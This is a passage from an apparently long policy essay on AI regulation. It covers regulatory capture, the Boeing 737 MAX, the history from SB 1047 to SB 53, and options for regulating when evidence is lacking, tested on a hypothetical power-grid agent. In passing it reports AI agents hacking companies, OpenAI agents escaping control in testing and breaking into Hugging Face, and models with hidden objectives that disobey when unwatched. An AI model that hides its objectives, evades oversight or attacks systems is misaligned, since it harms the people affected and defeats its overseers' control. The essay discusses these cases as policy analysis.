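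A company could reasonably worry that a government would leak its secrets, lose them to hackers, or hire someone who later joins a rival. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and every extra copy gives them another target. But the regulator may not need a copy, because her staff could work on the company's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to. They could spend a few days reading the redacted pages and questioning the people who produced the numbers, then judge for themselves how close the figure is to two. A visit like this would not let them judge how Anthropic divides its computing power, because the check was never finished. To do that, they would need a legal right, which the company could not withdraw, to see its computing records.

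## How do lobbying and regulatory capture change the standard that is set?

A regulator has a legal right to see a developer's computing records only if legislators write that right into law, and developers usually have a say in the wording. Developers lobby on nearly every choice in a safety standard, from which harms it covers to who checks compliance.

### Lobbying, advice and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it to. This definition excludes bad laws that legislators wrote without industry's help and good laws that companies asked for.

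Suppose a draft rule gives the vendor of the booking company's maintenance agent five minutes to restore a lost database. The vendor tells the regulator that restoring a large database safely takes an hour, and she changes the rule. If the vendor is right, this is useful expert advice, even though it saves the vendor money. But suppose the vendor also persuades her to count only the losses that customers report. Many customers never notice that an old record is missing, so this second change protects the vendor and leaves customers worse off.

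Regulatory capture is hard to establish in real cases because it requires showing that a policy goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, so people will disagree about which policies go against the public interest. Influence is also hard to show, because an official who sides with a company may have agreed with it all along.

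### Why a small group can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 per person, too little for most people to study oil policy or change their vote over it. The oil industry gained about $2.5 billion a year from the quota and so had a strong reason to lobby for it.

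Voters also choose between candidates, not individual policies. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who would have paid for those favours barely notice. Stigler thought industries most wanted control over who could enter the market, because newcomers would claim a share of any cash subsidy. The U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had allowed no new major airlines by the time he wrote.

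Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, consider Stigler's central claim exaggerated. Businesses often oppose costly regulation and lose, and within about a decade of his article the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But those states may also have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, which could explain the higher limits. ProMarket (2021) distinguishes the creation of a regulator, which industry often resists, from how the regulator later works.

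AI safety fits Stigler's argument fairly well. A catastrophe could harm almost anyone, but each person's share of the risk is small and uncertain, while a few companies would bear the cost of a stricter standard.

### Small changes to a safety standard

A company that wants a weaker standard can ask for a technical change to one part of it, rather than for permission to sell something dangerous. These invented examples show such changes for the maintenance agent.

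| Part | Strict version | Weaker version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Any permanent loss of customer data | Any permanent loss that a customer reports | Losses that nobody notices stop counting |
| Threshold | One loss in 100,000 repairs | One loss in 10,000 | Customers may lose data ten times as often |
| Accepted evidence | 95% confidence | "More likely than not" | The vendor needs 69,000 clean repairs instead of 300,000 |
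| Choice of auditor | The regulator assigns one | The vendor hires one from a licensed list | Auditors have to please the vendor to get work |
| Enforcement | No use on live servers without approval | A fine after a proven violation | The regulator has the burden of proof |

Lowering the required confidence is probably the hardest change to spot. At 50% confidence, the 3/p rule shrinks to about 0.69/p. The law would still set a limit of one loss in 100,000 repairs, but an agent slightly worse than the limit would have almost an even chance of passing. Seeing this takes some knowledge of statistics, so the public is unlikely to protest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than legislators and can produce better numbers.

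### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. Boeing employees represent the agency while remaining on the company's payroll. They helped certify the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

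American rules say that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a faulty sensor should not have been able to bring down a Boeing 737 MAX. But manufacturers first have to classify how serious each failure would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted nose-down movement within seconds, so it rated a failure of the MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic, and less demanding requirements applied. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The safety limit stayed the same, but Boeing's assumption about pilots determined how much evidence it had to produce.

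The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and calls this a result of regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five main factors, including conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also lobbied for a law that made it harder for the agency to take back delegated work. Congress passed it in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash.

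Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations were flawed if a compliant aircraft model could have two crashes in five months.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and calling the failure "capture" is their judgement. The FAA also had good reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the agency could not check every part itself. AI regulators will have the same reason to rely on developers. This reliance can be dangerous when no one challenges the company's assumptions, as happened with the 737 MAX.

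### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

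Companies set the agenda when they influence which questions politicians ask and which answers seem reasonable. Some experts worried that companies were doing this by publishing their own safety policies, which legislators could copy. This is roughly what happened, since the main laws on advanced AI now require developers to write such policies.

Most of the experts interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, but most did not think it had already happened in the United States. Seventeen interviews can identify plausible ways of influencing policy, but they can't show how often each one works. The interviews also took place before most of today's AI laws existed.

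In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 patterns of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, officials taking industry jobs, and governments repeating industry arguments. They counted 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles was "Regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 of them.

The total depends heavily on which articles the study included. Of these, 25 came from a set the researchers had collected because they dealt with capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' set but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Reuters may report little on lobbying, most of which happens in private.

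The patterns were also hard to identify. Two people independently read each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Some of the patterns, such as breaking copyright law, are misconduct that does not change any regulation.

Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether these patterns cause particular regulatory outcomes. An article may report that a company met a minister and that the minister later weakened a bill, but nobody knows what the minister would have done without the meeting. To show causation, researchers would need something like the comparison of bond ratings before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers. For AI laws, the closest substitute is to compare what companies asked for with how the text changed, and look for other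 explanations for the changes.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener was the main author of both California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
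| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The fines in SB 1047 were for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the fine for even the cheapest of these could have been about $10 million.

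OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several of them. One of the August 2024 amendments replaced "reasonable assurance", the standard for American nuclear plants, with "reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence. This shifted much of the burden of proof to the state, which would usually have to prove that a developer had been careless.

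Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and SB 53 built on their recommendations. The companies got most of what they wanted, but the governor and independent experts also gave reasons for a different kind of law.

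The removal of audits is harder to explain on public-interest grounds. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois adopted yearly audits less than a year later, so such a requirement was politically possible, and an audit would cost the largest companies very little.

New York's law changed in a similar way. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

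### Brussels and Washington

In Europe, companies have lobbied over which risks the rules cover and when they take effect. Early drafts of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to examine. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Birhane and colleagues say the Code was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Model developers had attended separate workshops with the Code's drafters.

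The drafters also had a practical reason to shorten the list, because a company can examine four risks more thoroughly than a dozen. The remaining four include loss of control, one of the hardest to assess. Companies captured the Code only partly, if at all, and Meta refused to sign even the final version.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main duties of the AI Act for two years. Four months later, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The timing suggests influence, but the missing technical standards were also a reason for the delay. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write such standards. If so, the lack of standards would be partly a result of lobbying, but one expert's suspicion is weak evidence.

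Wei and colleagues also cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. After leaving office, he became involved with Mistral and lobbied for looser rules on models like the company's. He would have brought both personal contacts and knowledge of how governments negotiate, and outsiders can't easily tell which helped more.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a federal plan under which developers that volunteered to work with the government on security and testing would get relief from state laws on frontier models. The pared-back executive order of June 2026 also made testing before release voluntary. A developer that declines a test doesn't have to show that its model is safe, so the order sets no standard of proof.

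The order resembles half of OpenAI's plan, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was responsible. The Trump administration had favoured light regulation since its first week in office. Congress has not passed the other half, a law overriding the states.

### What companies spend

Federal disclosure records show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that covers every issue it lobbies on. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of registered meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials were with industry.

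Companies and investors have put much more into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety bill in the state assembly and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Spending against one sponsor can discourage other legislators from backing strict AI bills long before anyone votes, and election results don't measure this effect.

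An analysis by the publication Transformer concluded that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few races. The results are evidence that money can't easily buy a victory on an issue that voters are watching. They are weaker evidence of how money affects the wording of an amendment that few people read.

### When the public starts paying attention

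In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked a state agency to study four additions to the law. Outside verifiers would work in large developers' offices, and developers would have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently checked. Models would have a "kill switch" that verifiers tested regularly, and companies would have to report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. He had also just signed a law that lets California certify independent verification organisations.

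The order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies and to people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. Stigler's argument helps explain why such incidents matter politically. Ordinary voters don't usually find it worthwhile to learn about AI policy, but a summer of news about hacking agents informs them without any effort on their part. Politicians then have more to lose by siding with the industry.

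The change shows that lobbying had not permanently settled the standard. It doesn't prove that the industry had captured Newsom in 2024, because he may have thought a shutdown requirement was premature then and justified after the incidents.

On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new AI laws before the legislature passed them. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised independent verification and "real shutdown authority". The state agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verifiers, which will help determine how independent the verifiers have to be. Fewer people are likely to be watching by then.

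### Do strict rules protect the biggest companies?

The opposite charge is that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues this using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while defending the bans only on moral grounds.

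In this comparison, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that their warnings make strict regulation respectable while the companies, which know the subject better than any legislator, help write it. The public then gets higher prices and fewer new products, just as if the companies had lobbied for their own protection. Metcalf (2025) also warns, in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, that safety regulation is vulnerable to capture.

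Compliance costs small companies proportionately more, because a $1 million audit takes a much larger share of their revenue. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models, which is close to the control over entry that Stigler described.

The theory of regulatory capture predicts that the laws will burden small companies, but the American state laws exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from most of their duties, including the Illinois audit. The criticism that a law burdens small companies applies more to the EU's law, whose main threshold is computing power. It would apply most to a system of approval before release, like the one in Schiff's bill, because a regulator could then keep a new competitor out of the market.

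The companies' lobbying positions are also mostly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, opposed SB 1047 and said it would hurt small companies, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using regulation to limit competition. One expert said rules were hardly needed to keep rivals out when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

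A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to match their practices. This explanation fits the record better. SB 53 is close to such a law, since leading developers already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed it. The same motive would lead a company to support a transparency law and oppose a limit on risk that it might fail to meet.

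If this is right, safety advocates may sometimes unintentionally help the largest companies by treating the spread of current industry practice as a victory. Raising the standard above current practice would reduce that problem, and exempting small developers would protect most start-ups. But a small developer can still build a dangerous model, so an exemption based on revenue could leave dangerous models outside the standard.

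R Street prefers private arrangements, such as insurers and competing standards bodies, arguing that a body that gave unreliable assurances would lose customers. Credit-rating agencies are one of its examples, but Moody's gave higher ratings than its rival when only Moody's charged bond issuers. Private bodies can be captured too, and an AI developer's customers cannot quickly discover that a body has underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe.

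### Which safeguards work?

Governments often make officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the U.S. financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because winning difficult cases showed their skill. Limits on job moves therefore seem most useful where an official makes decisions about a possible future employer, though neither study tested whether such limits work. An AI regulator could bar the person who reviews a developer's safety case from working for that developer for two years, but let her join a university or another evaluator at once.

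The best evidence, from the factory auditors in Gujarat, supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for AI research and auditing. A government could raise the money by charging developers a fee, as long as no developer could choose its evaluator or withhold payment after a bad report.

Disclosure helps outsiders find influence but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Because American lobbyists have to report their income, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) could show that those who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for access as well as expertise. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. It would probably help more if regulators also published each company's proposed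 changes to a standard and explained why they accepted any of them, so that anyone could see who had asked for a standard of "more likely than not".

Regulators with their own experts don't have to take a company's word for technical claims. Wei and colleagues see an urgent need to build this expertise, but one of their interviewees thought that technical staff in congressional offices sometimes made the strictest forms of regulation less likely. Those staff may have been influenced by industry thinking, or they may have seen that a proposal wouldn't work. Who pays them matters, because technology companies have funded some of these positions.

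The FAA has recently used its own inspectors to check delegated work. After the 737 MAX crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly and are the final check. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft. The FAA (2026) says eight months of inspections showed comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing in July 2026.

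This was a sensible test, and a regulator could copy it by having its own staff repeat some of an AI evaluator's assessments. But Boeing presumably knew the agency was comparing results, which gave it a reason to be careful. The test also covered the production of individual aircraft, whereas the 737 MAX's fatal flaw was in its design.

A regulator that uses such a test should decide beforehand what result would justify trusting the company again. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the government's inspector general had urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria before returning any delegated work to Boeing. The committee also cited continuing reports of pressure on the Boeing employees who represent the FAA. The FAA agreed to set the criteria by the end of September 2025, but in May it had already renewed Boeing's general authority to do certification work for another three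 years.

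## What should lawmakers do if the evidence cannot yet be produced?

Even a regulator with her own experts and no ties to the industry could find nothing in a vendor's file that settles whether its agent has a hidden objective, because nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for the most capable models. She can't avoid the decision by waiting, since the agent will be either on or off the market in the meantime.

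### The evidence dilemma

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start their Carnegie report on SB 53 from the evidence dilemma, in which an early rule may entrench a bad policy and a late one may leave people exposed. A legislature can repeal a bad rule but can't undo a catastrophe, which seems to favour acting early, although bad rules can be hard to remove. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, gives the example of the internet, whose early technical choices persisted even as new risks emerged. Having no safety rules is also an early choice that companies will build on.

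Waiting for evidence can allow harm even when the evidence eventually arrives. Newsom justified his 2024 veto partly by saying that regulation needed empirical evidence, and several members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Evidence of a lesser danger came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers learned a lot from the attack, but only after it had harmed another company.

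### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A clean record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

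They also point to the history of tobacco regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

This history is evidence that an industry can use calls for proof as a tactic, but not that everyone who calls for proof is doing so. Casper and colleagues warn against treating a diverse group of researchers and politicians as one camp. More usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone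 a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting shutdown procedures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one. Requiring documentation matters because companies otherwise have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court.

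Process rules don't settle who has the burden of proof for a particular agent while evidence accumulates. So people who agree about how little is known can still disagree about what to do, and they have proposed four main answers.

### Forbid it until it is proved safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More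 than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The institute also ran a poll of Americans, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The related figure in the poll is the 5% who support unregulated development, but supporting that is different from wanting a race.

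Supporters of prohibition argue that such a system could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to control it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles licensing, except that the condition applies to a whole technology rather than to individual products.

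A ban on models that outperform all humans is hard to apply because regulators can't measure whether a model does so until somebody has trained it. They would need a substitute, such as a cap on computing power, and would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scientists might also struggle to reach a consensus about systems that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker models, but the results may not hold for stronger ones.

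Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, want to ban systems much closer to current products. Their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divides AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides. At the fourth level, the model chooses which functions to run, when and how, but people decide which functions exist. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. The researchers would ban only the fifth level.

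They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. But they based this conclusion on sorting product descriptions, news stories and research under 14 values such as privacy and safety, and did not measure how often agents fail. Their analysis also lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as helping with more tasks. Many businesses now use agents that write and run code. The booking company's maintenance agent might fall under the ban, depending on whether its permissions count as limits set in advance.

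Their historical example supports a narrower rule. In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a strong reason to require human approval and an independent check before a machine does something irreversible, but a much weaker reason to stop an agent from rewriting a booking page.

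### License each system and make the developer prove its case

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting a developer go ahead once it has shown that certain risks are below limits a regulator sets. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control or leading to a biological weapons disaster, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

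They don't say what period these figures cover, which would make a large difference to the total risk. Suppose ten developers each release 20 models a year for ten years. If each developer is allowed a 1 in 100,000 risk of loss of control per year, the total risk over the decade is about 0.1%. If the limit applies to each model instead, the total is about 2%.

One licensing plan demands more evidence as systems combine more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

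| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

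The plan would prohibit any model that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use, until countries agree to lift the cap. California's proposed cap is similar but would limit an activity, recursive self-improvement.

The plan's requirements are light for a driverless car or a system that only predicts protein shapes, because each is strong in just one or two of the properties. They are strictest for a capable general-purpose agent, for which the evidence is weakest. Wasil and colleagues suggest one demanding test. A developer would receive perhaps 100 models that all behave identically on the test inputs, and would have to use their internal computations to identify the ones trained to disobey when nobody is watching. The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that work on those computations had not yet produced results that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Auditors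 have since found some planted objectives, but not often enough to establish how many they would miss.

Licensing has the same problem as a fixed ceiling on risk, because the authority would have to refuse nearly every advanced agent or accept guesses. Officials might lean towards refusal, since the public blames them for a disaster they approved but rarely notices a benefit they delayed. Industry pressure pushes them towards approval, as it did with the 737 MAX. The best reply to this objection is that a licence can be narrow. A developer that can't guarantee its agent's objectives may still be able to prove that the agent has no route to the backups.

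### Require disclosure now and set standards later

Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating" policies: published safety practices, outside evaluation, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They did not want lawmakers to wait for observed harm, and counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence. They noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

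Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article on evidence-based policy, also led by Rishi Bommasani, for being too vague and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Four months later, the California report recommended several of the measures that Casper and colleagues wanted. Researchers who disagree about when to restrict AI can evidently agree on collecting information about it.

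SB 53 put much of this approach into law, and Singer and colleagues now see three tasks for California: strengthening outside evaluation, ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. They also disclose that, after finishing their work, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, went to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. Their arguments may still be right, but readers should know that the policy they helped shape, which relies on trusting and verifying companies, covers both of their employers.

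Disclosure helps only if companies report what went wrong. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Lawmakers who choose disclosure therefore need to impose a broader duty to report near misses than SB 53 does, and they need the power to demand the underlying records. Even with these measures, a disaster could happen before the standards are ready.

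### Rely on liability, resilience and ordinary rules

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe, because there is no record of past cases to calibrate it against.

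In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose extraordinary measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts companies for what other people might do with their tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders used them to fix the flaws. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying experts to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These precautions work whichever model an attacker uses.

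They concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the U.S. federal government does badly, so their alternative depends on the government doing something it has so far neglected. Their argument is also mainly about people misusing AI, whereas an agent that already runs a hospital's software is inside the system defenders are trying to protect. And resilience takes time to build. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and soon exceed any estimate of its limits. That forecast is speculative, but METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes it harder to assume there is plenty of time.

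### California against OpenAI

Companies also have a reason to be careful if courts make them pay for harm, and California is testing how well this works. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which legislators did not write with AI in mind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

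The state can concentrate on what OpenAI knew and did, for which there are emails, logs and witnesses. It doesn't have to prove that the models had a hidden objective or were unsafe in every setting, so liability avoids the need for much of the missing evidence. Product liability would fit this case less well, because the models were experimental and no customer had bought them. Florida used it in its earlier suit over ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

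A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would protect people from future incidents. But nuisance cases can be slow. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000 and settled in 2019. A developer may replace its models dozens of times in 19 years.

### An agent for the power grid

Suppose a vendor offers an AI agent to a regional grid operator that supplies five million people. The agent would decide which power plants run, reroute electricity when a line fails and restore service after storms. For a year it has monitored the real grid and made decisions that nobody carried out, and engineers judged them better than the human operators' decisions. The vendor has no proof of what the agent's objectives are, and the agent could probably tell that its decisions had no effect.

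| Approach | Likely decision | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No full control until scientists agree that such agents are safe | Blackouts that the agent would have prevented |
| Licensing | No licence for full control, perhaps one for a smaller role | The same blackouts, or a wrong approval if the regulator settles for good test results |
| Disclosure | Go ahead, with published assessments, outside checks and incident reports | A major failure before anyone has learned enough to set a standard |
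| Liability and resilience | Go ahead under existing grid rules, with preparations for failure | Damage that no court can reverse and the vendor can't pay for |

Refusing the agent has a real downside. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, operators didn't recognise the trouble for more than an hour, and about 50 million people lost power. A good agent might have noticed the problem in seconds.

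The Statement on Superintelligence would not cover this agent unless it could also outperform all humans at most other cognitive tasks. Mitchell and colleagues would probably forbid the agent if it wrote its own control programs, but not if it chose among functions that engineers had written. Under the tiered plan, the decision would depend on whether the agent counted as general. The vendor would call it a narrow tool for running a grid, but a sceptical regulator would point out that its language model can also write malware.

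Under a disclosure law like SB 53, the grid operator could start using the agent without prior approval, unless its industry's rules required it.

American grid standards are already quite strict. They require certified operators in major control rooms and a grid that can survive the sudden loss of any single large line or power plant. Supporters of ordinary regulation could reasonably extend this rule to an AI agent by requiring the grid to survive the agent's worst single action. But the rule assumes that parts mostly fail one at a time, and an agent with a bad objective could disconnect 20 lines at once.

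Liability alone would not make the vendor careful enough. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $8 billion, so the expected damage is $80 million a year. If the vendor is worth $500 million and the victims would win in court half the time, its own expected loss is much smaller:

0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million = $2.5 million

The vendor would lose money by spending $10 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely, although the public would gain $70 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. But to set the premium, an insurer would need a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

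### Narrower permissions

Besides full control or no agent, the regulator could allow an agent that makes recommendations for human operators to approve. Suppose this agent would save $160 million a year, and one that ran the grid alone would save $200 million. Compared with having no agent, full control would justify up to an added 2.5% yearly risk of the $8 billion blackout. Compared with the advisory agent, it would save only $40 million more, which justifies up to an added 0.5%. Nobody can measure either risk precisely, but the regulator can set a limit on added risk that is five times stricter for moving from advice to full control.

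Approval protects the public only if operators think about each recommendation. An operator who gets 500 a shift will soon approve them without thinking. The vendor could let the agent make small, reversible changes alone and require approval only for decisions such as cutting off power to a city. Separate protective equipment, which the agent can't reprogram, should still disconnect overloaded lines.

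### Staged release

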